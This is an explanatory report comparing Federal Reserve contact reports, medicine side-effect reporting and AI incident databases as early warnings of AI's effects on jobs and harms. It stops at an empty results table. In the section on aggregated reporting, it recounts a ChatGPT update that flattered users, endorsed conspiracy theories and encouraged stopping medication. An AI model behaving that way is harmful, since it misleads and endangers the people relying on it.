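# Networks of qualitative reports as early warning of AI's spread and harms

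## What a reporting network is and how three existing kinds work

In a reporting network, people close to events tell a central office what they are seeing, mostly in words. Central banks run such networks to follow the economy between official statistics, and medicines regulators run them to find side effects that clinical trials missed. In recent years volunteers, non-profit groups and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, have built looser systems for reporting harms that involve artificial intelligence. A *standing network* is a stricter kind, in which a central office asks a fixed set of people or organisations what they are seeing, at regular intervals and in a common format. Whether a standing network of businesses, hospitals, schools and regulators could detect the changes AI causes before they appear in quantitative data is an open question. Nobody seems to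 have published a plan for exactly this kind of network, so most of the evidence comes from systems built for other purposes.

Suppose an employer stops hiring juniors because software now does the work they used to learn on. The personnel manager knows at once, but the applicants never find out why nobody called back. Or suppose an AI-written summary of a hospital patient's notes leaves out an allergy. A pharmacist may catch the omission, or nobody may. If pupils pass round a faked image of a classmate, they know about it days before any teacher does.

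Each case may be reported in a different way. The employer may mention the decision to an economist who calls every couple of months from a regional bank of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. That would be a *contact report*, a qualitative account that a business or community source gives to the Federal Reserve. The pharmacist may write a *case report*, an account of one suspected harm such as a side effect or an AI incident, but on the hospital's own form, which may never leave the hospital. The faked image may become public only when a parent calls a newspaper. Real firms have reported cases like the employer's. Fortune (2025) quoted the Federal Reserve's November 2025 summary of regional conditions, in which a few firms noted that "artificial intelligence replaced entry-level positions".

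### Five dates

Claims that a network is "early" are hard to compare without knowing which of five dates they start from. The *event* date is when the thing happens, such as when the allergy drops out of the summary. The *notice* date is when somebody on the spot recognises that something is wrong or different. The *report* date is when an account reaches whoever collects such accounts. The *signal* date is when a reader of the accounts sees a pattern strong enough to justify investigation, though a signal does not prove a cause. The *action* date is when somebody with the power to change things does so, through a warning, a recall, a new rule or an interest-rate decision.

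In a version of the hospital case with invented dates, the software omits the allergy on 3 March, and a pharmacist catches the omission on 5 March and sends in a form on 12 March. On 20 April a reviewer notices that four hospitals have sent similar accounts, and on 1 June the regulator writes to every hospital that uses the software. If the first national count of such errors comes out on 15 September, the reports gave a *lead time* of 148 days. Lead time is the time from a usable warning (here the signal on 20 April) to the first quantitative data that shows the same change. It would be negative if the count had come out on 1 April, and the regulator would then have learned nothing new from the forms.

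The employer's case fits this scheme less neatly, since a firm that leaves one junior post empty in March and another in June may not see this as a decision until the autumn. *Under-reporting* is the share of real events that nobody reports, either because nobody notices them or because those who do keep quiet. Automatic monitoring catches some of these events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The paper adds that the developer and the firm using a system may both be unable to see harms spread thinly over many people, in which case detection depends entirely on those affected.

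### From anecdote to statistic

If a restaurant owner tells a dinner guest that an AI system now answers the phone, that is an *anecdote*. Nobody selected the owner or set the question, and nobody recorded the owners who would have said the opposite. A *structured report* can contain the same account, but in a form designed in advance, with fields for the date, place, product and what happened, so that readers can compare accounts. Case reports about medicines fit this definition strictly, while contact reports to the Federal Reserve fit it only loosely.

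A *sample survey* starts from a list of the whole population. The statistician draws names so that each has a known chance of selection, asks the people drawn the same questions, and, if enough of them answer, can estimate a share for the whole population with a margin of error. An *administrative statistic* is a by-product of running something, such as payroll tax, hospital billing or school enrolment. It covers nearly everybody but has only the fields the administrators needed, which are unlikely to include whether AI was the reason for a change.

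A report often includes an *attribution*, the reporter's judgement that AI, or a medicine, caused what they saw. It hardly ever includes the *exposure*, the number of people or decisions the product reaches, which is the denominator of any rate of harm. Four bad summaries out of forty and four out of four million are very different problems, but the reviewer sees the same four reports in either case.

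### The Beige Book and the regional surveys

The Federal Reserve has twelve regional Reserve Banks, each responsible for one District of the country. Eight times a year they publish the Beige Book, a summary of what their contacts have told them. According to the Daily Herald's *How the Fed compiles the Beige Book, at a glance*, Arthur Burns, then the Fed's chairman, came up with the idea in 1970. Until then, the Banks' presidents had used the policy meeting to pass on what they heard from local businesses, and Burns thought the members should have it in writing beforehand. The report was originally called the Red Book and had a red cover. The San Francisco Fed's *What Is the Beige Book?* explains that it was given a neutral cover and released to the public in 1983.

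The Banks choose their contacts deliberately rather than at random. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Beige Book* (2026), they try to curate a diverse set of sources who can give accurate and objective information. They gather material from reports by the directors of each Bank and its branches, from interviews, and from online questionnaires that businesses, community organisations, economists and market experts fill in. Fed staff interviewed for *The Beige Book* (2025) also mention phone calls and round tables, and say that each Bank collects a little differently. They most want contacts to tell them how things differ from six or eight weeks ago.

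A contact's remark then goes through two rounds of summary. The staff of each Bank write a chapter on their own District, and the Banks take turns writing a national summary. The Cleveland Fed's *Fourth District Beige Book* (2026), dated 25 November and part of the latest edition, covers Ohio, western Pennsylvania, eastern Kentucky and the northern panhandle of West Virginia. In the edition that closed in late August 2026, Boston's chapter mentioned moderate layoffs in higher education, a hiring freeze at one college, and openings for recent graduates that were better than a year earlier but still scarce for the number of applicants. The national summary's paragraph on labour markets had one sentence on AI, reporting that Districts had seen both positive and negative effects on demand for labour. The writers grade change with a few words (slight, modest, moderate, robust) and count the Districts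 that report it. They rarely give the number of contacts behind a sentence, beyond "one contact" or "some firms".

Each edition has a cut-off date. The Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2026) for September came out on the 2nd and used information the Banks had by 24 August, nine days earlier. The *Beige Book Report* (2026) for June had a gap of seven days. The report is published two weeks before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates.

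Several of the Banks, among them New York, Philadelphia, Richmond, Kansas City and Dallas, also run monthly business surveys that ask whether orders, prices or the number of employees rose, fell or stayed the same since last month. New York sends its manufacturing survey to about 200 executives at the start of each month, roughly half of them answer, and the Bank publishes the results around the middle of that month. Because the Bank asks the same pool of executives the same questions each time, the survey is closer to a standing network than the Beige Book is, although executives only choose one of three answers and don't describe what happened.

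The Banks turn the answers into a *diffusion index*, which is the percentage of firms reporting a rise minus the percentage reporting a fall:

D = 100 × (firms reporting a rise − firms reporting a fall) ÷ (all firms answering)

Suppose twenty firms answer the question about employees, and seven report a rise, four a fall and nine no change. The index is 35 − 20 = +15. If three instead report a rise, none a fall and seventeen no change, the index is 15 − 0, which is also +15, though far fewer firms report a change. The index shows how widely a change has spread but not how large it is. A firm that hires one clerk and a firm that hires five hundred each count once as a rise. Some other surveys add half of the "no change" share to the share reporting a rise, so that 50 means no change on balance. The first example then gives 35 + 22.5 = 57.5, which is the same information on a different scale.

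The regular monthly questions may not show that an employer has stopped hiring juniors, because they do not separate junior from senior posts. If three juniors leave and the firm hires three senior staff, it would correctly report no change in its number of employees. The Banks can add one-off questions on a topic, as the New York Fed has done for AI.

### Case reports about medicines

*Pharmacovigilance* is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Its basic unit is the individual case report, which must have an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. Most of the classic reports are spontaneous, meaning that a doctor or patient sent them in unprompted and outside any study. Companies also receive solicited reports through organised schemes such as patient-support programmes. Regulators and drug companies agree on common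 rules through a body called the ICH. The current version of these rules, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in the European Union on 18 March 2026. Reports that qualify as urgent are due within 15 calendar days, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation.

The United Kingdom collects reports of suspected reactions to medicines through the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency now runs it. Doctors, pharmacists, nurses, patients and carers can report voluntarily, but companies that hold a licence for a medicine must report the serious reactions they learn of. The agency asks for reports of every suspected reaction to new medicines, and mainly of serious reactions to older medicines in adults.

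The American system for drugs also allows some people to report and requires others to. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), health professionals, patients, relatives and lawyers can report either to the agency or to the manufacturer, and manufacturers must forward the reports they receive as regulations specify. For years the reports went into FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, where staff coded each reaction with terms from a standard medical dictionary. On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved the data into a new system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, covering products from drugs and vaccines to cosmetics and animal food. When it launched AEMS, the FDA promised to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly.

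Vaccines have a separate system, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anyone can file a report. According to VAERS, manufacturers must report every adverse event that comes to their attention, whatever they think caused it. Doctors and nurses have a narrower legal duty. The FDA says they must report any event that the manufacturer lists as a reason not to give further doses, and any event in an official table that happens within the period the table sets. The agencies encourage them to report other adverse events but don't require it.

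VAERS staff accept all reports without judging whether the vaccine was responsible. The reporter makes that attribution and need not be sure of it. For serious cases, staff try to obtain the medical records. Analysts then look for signals, which the CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* defines as patterns, or an unusually high number of reports, for a given vaccine. A signal may lead to a separate study, which, unlike the reports, can address cause. The CDC also warns that when more people hear about side effects, they may report any health problem that follows a vaccination. A rise in reports caused by publicity, without a rise in events, is called *stimulated reporting*. Exposure data are usually missing because the agencies seldom know how many people have had a given vaccine. According to the VAERS guide to the data, reports cover only a small fraction of actual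 events. Serious or unexpected events are probably more likely to be reported than sore arms, most of which go unreported.

On 8 October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would let people file VAERS reports by phone and require electronic health records to capture suspected vaccine reactions. It also proposed paying physicians for reporting. In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott objects that the payment would raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise.

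VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, receives case reports from national centres in more than 150 countries, not directly from patients and doctors. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains the database and searches it for combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected. A reaction too rare to stand out in one country may show up when the centre pools reports from many, although the national schemes differ in who reports and how much.

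### Incident databases for AI

An AI *incident database* is a public collection of case reports drawn mostly from the news. The three main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. AIID was inspired by the failure records kept in aviation and computer security. AIAAIC lists disputes as well as incidents.

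Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared AIID and AIAAIC and sent an incident to each to learn how submission works. Anyone may submit, voluntarily and without reward, and editors review submissions before publishing them. On 5 May 2024 AIAAIC held 905 entries and AIID 657 (both have grown since). Four named people had submitted about half of the AIID incidents. The articles behind them came most often from *The Guardian*, then from *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. The two databases shared only six fields, such as the date, the developer and the deployer. Only AIID records who suffered the alleged harm, and only AIAAIC records the country and the sector. The OECD's monitor also relies on the press, using software to sift articles and group those about the same event. Agarwal and Nene found that it took no submissions from the public.

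So the report date for an AI incident is usually the day a journalist's article appears. A report of the faked image at the school passes from pupil to parent to newspaper to submitter to editor, and a case the school settles quietly never reaches the database. Hospitals and medicines regulators have direct channels for reporting reactions to drugs. The AI databases have nothing quite equivalent, although new laws in the European Union and some American states require companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities.

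The databases also define an incident differently. AIID defines it as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has directly or indirectly led to actual harm, which may be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. AIAAIC requires a sudden event that has become public and amounts to a crisis, loss or disruption, and the harm may be actual or only possible. Sidhu and colleagues compare these definitions and find that they differ mainly on whether to include harm that could have happened but did not.

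In the opening cases, the missing allergy that the pharmacist catches in time is an incident for AIID but not for the OECD, which calls events that could plausibly lead to harm *hazards*. The faked image probably qualifies as an incident under all three definitions once it becomes public. The employer's decision to stop hiring juniors probably qualifies under none, because it is a gradual change rather than a distinct event, so an incident database is the wrong place to look for it. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether the same software dropping allergies in forty hospitals counts as one incident or forty.

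AIID hosts several taxonomies for classifying incidents. Some sort incidents by the harm done and one by the technical cause of failure, but AIID's editors haven't applied any of them to the whole database. In the taxonomy of causes, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is about as close as the AI databases come to recording how certain an attribution is.

### When the official figures arrive

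The best-known official figure on the American labour market comes from the monthly jobs report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a large sample of employers how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and it normally publishes the total on the first Friday of the following month. It revises each figure in the next two monthly reports as late answers arrive. Once a year it also adjusts the series to match unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employers and are published about five months after each quarter ends. The process does not record why an employer left a post empty.

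A government shutdown in late 2025 delayed official statistics. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, pointed out that the November figures for employment, consumer prices, producer prices and retail sales would not be ready for the Committee's meeting on 9–10 December. The Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2025) for November was already out by then, with information up to 17 November.

The Census Bureau has a faster instrument, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a true sample survey that includes questions on AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues describe its sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six panels, in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. The Bureau contacts each business once every twelve weeks for a year, asks mainly about the previous two weeks and the next six months, and publishes results every two weeks. When it asked a special set of AI questions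 between December 2023 and February 2024, around 16% of businesses responded, or about 164,500 firms. The survey measures whether a business uses AI and, separately, whether its employment is rising or falling.

While waiting for official data, economists use a *nowcast*, an estimate of the current value of a figure that has not yet been published. The Cleveland Fed maintains one for inflation. Because a nowcast draws on quantitative series that are already published, it can give early estimates only of numbers that somebody collects, which excludes figures such as the number of junior jobs lost to software.

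Whether the Beige Book or the payroll count comes out first depends on when the change happens. If the employer stops hiring juniors on 7 July 2026, one day after the cut-off for the Federal Reserve's July *Beige Book Report* (2026), the regional Bank's staff might hear of it that week, but the first public edition that could include the remark comes out on 2 September, 57 days after the change. The July payroll count, which covers the period around the 12th, is due in early August and so comes out first. If the employer stops on 23 August instead, the remark can be in print ten days later, while the first payroll count that could include the change is September's, due about forty days after the change, at the start of October. In either case the payroll figure is a total of roughly 160 million jobs, too large to show one firm's empty junior posts.

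## Three views of what such a network could do for AI

Nobody has defended or attacked the whole idea of a standing network on AI, but people do argue about its parts. Central bankers discuss what conversations with businesses are worth, computer scientists ask how users could report faults in AI systems, and economists debate which questions belong in official surveys. Their arguments suggest roughly three views: that reports come first and can justify action, that better statistics would provide the warning instead, and that reports should be used to decide what to measure. Few of these writers would rely on a single source of information, and they differ mainly over which to build first.

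### Reports come first

This view has three premises: people who see a change firsthand know about it before anyone counts it, a survey measures only what its designers thought to ask about, and it is reasonable to act on enough similar reports without waiting for a measurement.

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, argued for the first premise in October 2025, while a government shutdown was delaying official figures. "Anecdotes become data," he said. According to Reuters' *US economic activity little changed, employment stable in recent weeks, Fed says*, he said a policymaker may hear the same story from contacts for six or twelve months until a new one suddenly appears. He added that these turning points often show up in conversations before they show up in the data. On this account, the useful information is the change in what contacts say, which is a reason to ask the same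 people each time. If the contacts change every round, a new story may only reflect the change in contacts.

The Federal Reserve's *Beige Book* page makes a more guarded claim, that the contacts' information supplements data and can help identify emerging trends that "may not be readily apparent in the available economic data".

*How Anecdotes Inform the Fed* (Holland, 2025) explains why staff at the Richmond Fed gather reports from local contacts. Urvi Neelakantan, a policy economist there, says that the newest data available in June describe May, whereas a contact can talk about plans for the next three to six months. A personnel manager who decides in autumn not to replace next spring's juniors could tell the Bank then, before any payroll record could show it. Contacts can also explain a figure, for instance whether a manufacturer's stocks are piling up because sales are weak or because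 it expects a surge in orders. They also provide information about small towns and rural areas, where nearly a quarter of the Richmond District's people live and where data often don't exist in enough detail to analyse. The Bank's president, Tom Barkin, and his team had more than 3,600 conversations and other contacts with businesses and communities in 2024, almost half of them in rural areas.

Holland's main example is the Fed's policy meeting of 30–31 October 2007. William Poole, then president of the St. Louis Fed, said that two weeks earlier he had firmly intended to recommend no change in interest rates. After talking to his Bank's directors and phoning contacts, he favoured a cut of a quarter of a percentage point, because what he heard was softer than the official figures. The recession appeared in those figures months later. Holland chose this episode because the contacts turned out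 to be right, and doesn't list the times when contacts were gloomy and no downturn followed. Researchers have tested the Beige Book's record over decades, which is better evidence than any single meeting.

For harms from AI systems, the most detailed version of the view comes from computer science. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) starts from OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version was sycophantic, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. The company had not spotted the problem beforehand, and Dai and colleagues think luck played a part in its discovery. The flattery affected nearly everyone, and posts about it were funny. A fault that affected only a small group and was dull to read about would not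 spread like that, so they propose a permanent channel for reporting such faults.

Their framework, *aggregated individual reporting*, works as follows:

1. Somebody chooses one system to evaluate, such as the software that summarises notes in a hospital, rather than AI in general.
2. That choice settles who can report, namely anyone the system affects. In the hospital this would include doctors, pharmacists and patients.
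3. An administrator collects the reports. This can be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity.
4. The administrator combines the reports as they arrive and looks for a pattern in how the system behaves.
5. When the pattern meets some condition, the administrator acts.

A developer that runs the network can fix the faults people report, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside administrator knows little beyond what the reports contain and cannot change the system, but it can take legal action or seek press coverage.

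Dai and colleagues give two examples of how reports might be combined. In the first, which they studied at a real hospital system, clinicians comment on an AI tool that drafts their notes, and the researchers group similar comments. They might find that the tool tends to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital system would then tell the company and give its clinicians guidelines. In the second, which is hypothetical, a non-profit collects reports from people whom a bank's lending algorithm has turned down, recording only their demographic details. The starting assumption (the null hypothesis) is that no group suffers disproportionately. A statistical test is repeated as reports come in, and it is designed to limit the chance of a false alarm however often the results are checked. The method has to assume that groups don't differ too much in how readily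 they report.

Dai and colleagues insist on aggregation because they think reports achieve little without it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends. VAERS analysts, by contrast, routinely look for such patterns.

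Unlike a standing network, an aggregated reporting system covers one product and depends on people writing in unprompted, which makes silence hard to interpret. If thirty-six of forty hospitals never write in, the central office can't tell whether they had no problems, didn't notice them, or had no time to write. In a standing network, the office regularly asks all forty, so it learns which hospitals report having seen nothing.

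Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give the clearest defence of the premise that surveys miss what nobody expected, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, Gavin Newsom. They argue that adverse-event reporting finds new sources of risk without requiring regulators to specify the harms in advance. The method is to define a reportable event by its outcome, such as material harm to life, property or financial interests, and to leave the cause open. A survey designer would have had to suspect that summaries omit allergies before asking about it, but a form for reporting harm to patients could pick this up anyway. Bommasani and colleagues add that reporting costs companies relatively little, since they bear the cost only when something goes wrong.

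*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, explains that such a network should matter for AI in particular because many of AI's risks depend on context and may become apparent only after release, which limits what testing beforehand can catch. Three of the paper's four authors also contributed to the California report, so the two documents count as one line of support.

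The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because some earlier systems had such broad criteria that useful reports risked getting lost among the rest. Agencies would then widen the list as they learn. That seems sensible, but a narrow list is less likely to catch harms nobody foresaw, at least in the early years. The report also leaves out AI's effects on work, so its argument covers the pharmacist's case far better than the employer's.

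### Improve the numbers instead

Some economists also worry that policymakers will learn of AI's effects too late, but they would rather improve official statistics. They say these statistics are slow and vague about AI because of choices that agencies can change. In their view, only a sample drawn from a complete list, or records that cover nearly everybody, can show how common something is. They also argue that once people know which question matters, an agency can add it to an existing survey.

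Goldschlag (2026) makes this case in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. He shows the need for good numbers by comparing estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025, which run from 9% to 78%. The highest comes from researchers who asked executives about any AI-related technology, including robotics. Even within one survey, the share can depend on the wording. It rose from 10% to 17% in the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey when the bureau stopped asking about AI "in the production of goods and services" and asked about any business function. If careful surveys disagree this much on a simple count, a few dozen conversations are unlikely to establish the right figure.

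Besides the Census Bureau's two-weekly survey, the government already collects hiring data quickly. Employers must report every new hire to a state directory within 20 days, and the states pass these records to a national directory at least twice a month. Goldschlag would combine the national directory with the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a Census series on employment, hires and departures that draws on unemployment-insurance records and comes out about three quarters late. He would add each worker's occupation, which the agencies could get from tax returns or from the states (Washington State already requires employers to supply it). He would also link these data to the survey answers on AI, so that researchers could compare hiring at firms that do and don't use AI.

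Under this plan, no single record would show that an employer had stopped hiring juniors. But if several thousand employers did the same, the directory would record fewer new hires in the affected occupations, probably within a month or two, and the survey link would show whether the drop was larger at firms using AI. A Beige Book contact can't provide that comparison. But the plan has not been put into practice, and some existing sources are far slower. The Annual Business Survey's 2023 questions on AI covered 2020 to 2022, and the results came out in autumn 2024.

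The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) also calls for the states' wage records to include occupations. It proposes adding three short questions to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the unemployment rate. The questions would cover whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. The same people already answer questions about their jobs, hours and earnings, so researchers could connect AI use with changes in users' work and pay.

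The two proposals differ over the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which collects monthly data from firms on vacancies, hires, resignations and layoffs. Goldschlag would add a question on whether a firm uses AI, and perhaps one on how many hires and departures were due to AI. The Foundation would give AI questions there a low priority, because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month and a longer form might discourage some of them from responding. But they partly agree. The Foundation mainly objects to a suggestion from a group of senators to collect the occupations and wages of people joining and leaving, and Goldschlag also thinks the survey is the wrong place for occupations.

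Usage data from AI companies could be faster than any survey. In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose a Generative AI Intensity Index as an early warning system for changes in work. Large AI providers already count the tokens (short pieces of text) that their models process. The index would convert these counts to a common unit and sort them by industry and region, without naming individual customers. If use of generative AI surges in legal services, the demand for legal staff may be about to change, and a state could prepare training before anybody loses a job.

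This is meant to have the same advantage as the contact reports, since use of the technology comes before its effects on employment. But a surge in use is a warning only in a loose sense, because the index would not show whether law firms needed fewer juniors or were taking on more work.

An American Economic Association working session in January 2025 gave priority to representative data from large government surveys of businesses. According to its summary, AI's effects across the economy can't be measured accurately without these surveys, although participants didn't agree on every point.

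Supporters of this approach admit most of its weaknesses. In the two-weekly survey's tables by state, about 28% of the figures are missing because the Census Bureau withholds numbers that might reveal confidential information. Companies can stop publishing their data whenever doing so no longer benefits them. Neither surveys nor wage records alone can establish that AI caused a change, since firms often adopt it while expanding or reorganising.

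Goldschlag argues that the longer a firm uses AI, the more it changes around the technology, and the harder it becomes for managers to say what AI itself did. He therefore expects firms' own assessments to be useful during the transition and to get worse afterwards. If he is right, contacts' opinions about AI are more useful now than they will be in several years, which is a reason to start any network soon. Survey questions that ask firms how AI has affected their staffing would become less useful for the same reason.

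Nearly all of these proposals concern jobs and output, and none would count allergies omitted from patient records or faked images of pupils. That focus is reasonable for economists, but it means the case for better numbers is much less developed for hospitals and schools.

### Use reports to decide what to measure

In pharmacovigilance, signals in the case reports lead to separate studies, a rule that borrows from both of the other positions. A network that applied this rule to AI would mainly produce a list of things worth measuring.

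This view combines the California point that reports can reveal harms nobody listed with the economists' point that reports cannot give a rate. It adds that nobody can measure everything, since each new question takes up respondents' time, as the Foundation for American Innovation complained about lengthening the job openings survey. Agencies therefore need a way to choose what to measure, and reports from people close to events are a cheap one.

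Some writers on AI incidents hold something close to this. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) start with a *monitoring question* that has a fixed form: how many harmful events occur per period among some group that has an opportunity for harm? For the hospital software, the question might be how many of its summaries of patients' notes leave out a recorded allergy each month. To answer it, staff could compare a few hundred summaries with the original notes and get a rate, which the four pharmacists' forms could not have given them.

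Mengesha and colleagues then estimate the harm and the exposure separately. Incident reports set a minimum for the harm, because the true number cannot be lower than the recorded one. If experts cannot narrow an estimate to within a factor of a hundred, the analyst declines to give one, and Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a finding. It may be the most useful finding for deciding where to collect data next. Their method doesn't require that reports prompted the question, so it only partly matches the drug regulators' rule.

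Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, likewise treat incident counts as a noisy signal rather than a measure of risk. They define six phases that a type of harm can pass through, from no recorded occurrence, through rare occurrence and rapid expansion, to a stage where the harm is rare because safeguards work. They first built a statistical procedure to assign the phases, correcting for reporting delays, exposure and media attention. They judged it inadequate by itself, so experts in the field now decide the phase using the statistics. They suggest a response for each phase, such as closer monitoring when a harm is rare and compulsory reporting or audits when it is spreading. This paper shares three authors with the one on monitoring questions, so their agreement is not surprising.

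Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to link incident reports to data on how much people use AI and for what, and to connect both to specific remedies. They would ask companies for figures including usage by sector, which is much the same information that Makridis and Brynjolfsson want for their index. A rise in complaints about AI that screens job applications, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how many employers have started using it.

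The same sequence could work for jobs. The Census Bureau can change the AI questions in its two-weekly survey fairly quickly, and Goldschlag notes that academic surveys have sometimes justified adding questions to federal ones. Contact reports might do the same. If contacts in four Federal Reserve Districts mentioned within a few months that they had stopped hiring juniors, the next set of special questions could cover junior posts at every firm in the sample. Nobody cited here has proposed exactly this step, but the contact reports and special questions it would use already exist.

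Sidhu and colleagues caution that collecting incident reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk, and a rule that sends every pattern to a study depends on somebody having the money and authority to carry the study out. A study can also take too long. OpenAI withdrew its ChatGPT update within about a week in response to complaints. Users could plainly see the fault, and the older version could be restored, so a study of how often the model flattered people would mainly have prolonged the problem. The rule suits cases where the cause is in doubt or the remedy is disruptive, such as taking a useful product away from hundreds of hospitals.

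### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points, and evidence from economics, medicine and AI incidents bears on all of them.

To come first, reports must arrive before the best available numbers, including new-hire records and surveys run every two weeks, as well as the slow official series. If Goldschlag's plan worked as he hopes, the contacts' lead on hiring might shrink to a few weeks, except where they can report plans. Someone who uses reports only to choose what to measure can accept a shorter lead, or none, provided the existing statistics don't cover the subject at all.

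A second dispute is about selection, since the Fed picks its contacts but people who report a faulty AI system choose to do so themselves. Musalem's argument holds if the bias is steady, because he listens for a change in the story. It fails if the bias changes, as it would if news about AI prompted more people to report problems, an effect called stimulated reporting. Goldschlag and the Foundation would reply that a proper sample largely avoids the problem. A skewed set of reporters is less of a problem when the reports are used to choose what to measure, although it can still send investigators to the wrong place or leave out whole groups.

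Another problem is noise, because with enough contacts, some new story will turn up in every round, and most will lead nowhere. Holland concedes that interpreting such small samples takes expertise and context. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response they trigger. Needlessly adding a question to a survey does little harm, but needlessly changing interest rates or withdrawing a medical product does a lot.

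Proponents of all three views agree that reports lack a denominator, a measure of exposure to AI. They disagree about whether it is possible to act without one and whether AI companies will supply it. The Brookings index assumes that providers will share their counts in a common format, but the Foundation for American Innovation describes the usage data that companies hold today as inconsistently defined and often unavailable to researchers.

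Finally, people have to be willing to report, and somebody has to act on what they say. The better-numbers plan depends less on goodwill because the law already requires employers to file wage records and new-hire reports. A network of businesses, hospitals, schools and regulators would depend heavily on goodwill unless the law required reporting, and many members would have reasons to keep quiet about their own mistakes. Using reports to choose what to measure requires the most from the recipients, who must pay for a study and then act on the result.

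## Do contact reports run ahead of official economic figures?

Timeliness is the easiest of the disputed points to test, because the Federal Reserve has kept the text of every Beige Book since May 1970 and economists can compare each edition with what the official figures eventually showed for the same weeks. An edition can be earlier than the official figures without predicting the future. The government first estimates growth for January to March at the end of April, so an edition that correctly describes that quarter in early March comes about seven weeks before the estimate. It does so by reporting what contacts already know about the present, whereas a prediction made in March would describe April to June. Reports that are only earlier than an unpublished figure can still provide lead time, but the lead can't be much longer than the delay in publishing the figure.

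### How sentences become a score

To compare contact reports with growth rates, researchers have to turn words into numbers. At first, people read the reports and scored them. Rolnick and Runkle (1999), in *The Federal Reserve's Beige Book*, used scores from two Minneapolis Fed economists, who read 265 national summaries and graded output in half-point steps from +2 (very strong and expanding) to −2 (very weak and declining). Gascon and Martorana (2024), in *The Beige Book and the Business Cycle*, a St. Louis Fed paper, used software to count words from lists. They also built separate indexes for events such as political shocks and natural disasters, which distort the usual measures of tone.

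Most recent studies use FinBERT, a language model with extra training on financial text. It sorts whole sentences into positive, negative and neutral, taking account of how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Burke and Nelson (2025), in *Appendix to Current Policy Perspectives 25-15*, discard the neutral sentences and calculate:

S = (positive sentences − negative sentences) ÷ (positive sentences + negative sentences)

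A District chapter with twelve positive, eighteen negative and ten neutral sentences scores (12 − 18) ÷ 30 = −0.2, on a scale from −1 to +1. The score has the same weakness as the diffusion index, since a sentence about a few layoffs counts as much as one about a closed factory.

The Bank of England's regional agents and the Reserve Bank of Australia's liaison staff also interview firms, but they score what they hear. Their scores can reflect things that never reach a written summary, but depend more on their own judgement. The American studies instead score the written reports with FinBERT, which readers in 1985 did not have. They therefore test how much information the text contained, which may be more than any reader at the time got out of it.

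### Growth now and growth next quarter

*Do Anecdotes Matter?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper by Du, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026), reports the longest recent test. It compares the FinBERT score of each quarter's last Beige Book with growth in real GDP, the economy's output adjusted for inflation. The correlation since 1970 is 0.32, or 0.43 if the data stop before the pandemic. Perfect agreement would be 1, so the text follows the economy only loosely. The scores are mostly below zero even in good years, which Du and colleagues attribute to the Beige Book's conservative style.

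Their main tests cover the 159 quarters from spring 1980 to the end of 2019. Each is a regression, which estimates how much growth differs between quarters with high and low scores when other known quantities are held equal. Growth in an earlier quarter is always one of these, because strong quarters tend to follow strong quarters. Du and colleagues then add three rivals to the Beige Book:

- the gap between the yields on two-year and ten-year government bonds
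- a San Francisco Fed index of the tone of economic news
- the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that began in 1968

The table gives the estimated difference in annual growth, in percentage points, when the Beige Book score is one point higher (for example, +0.5 instead of −0.5). Standard errors are in brackets, and chance could easily produce an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error.

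| Other information in the model | Growth in the same quarter | Growth in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
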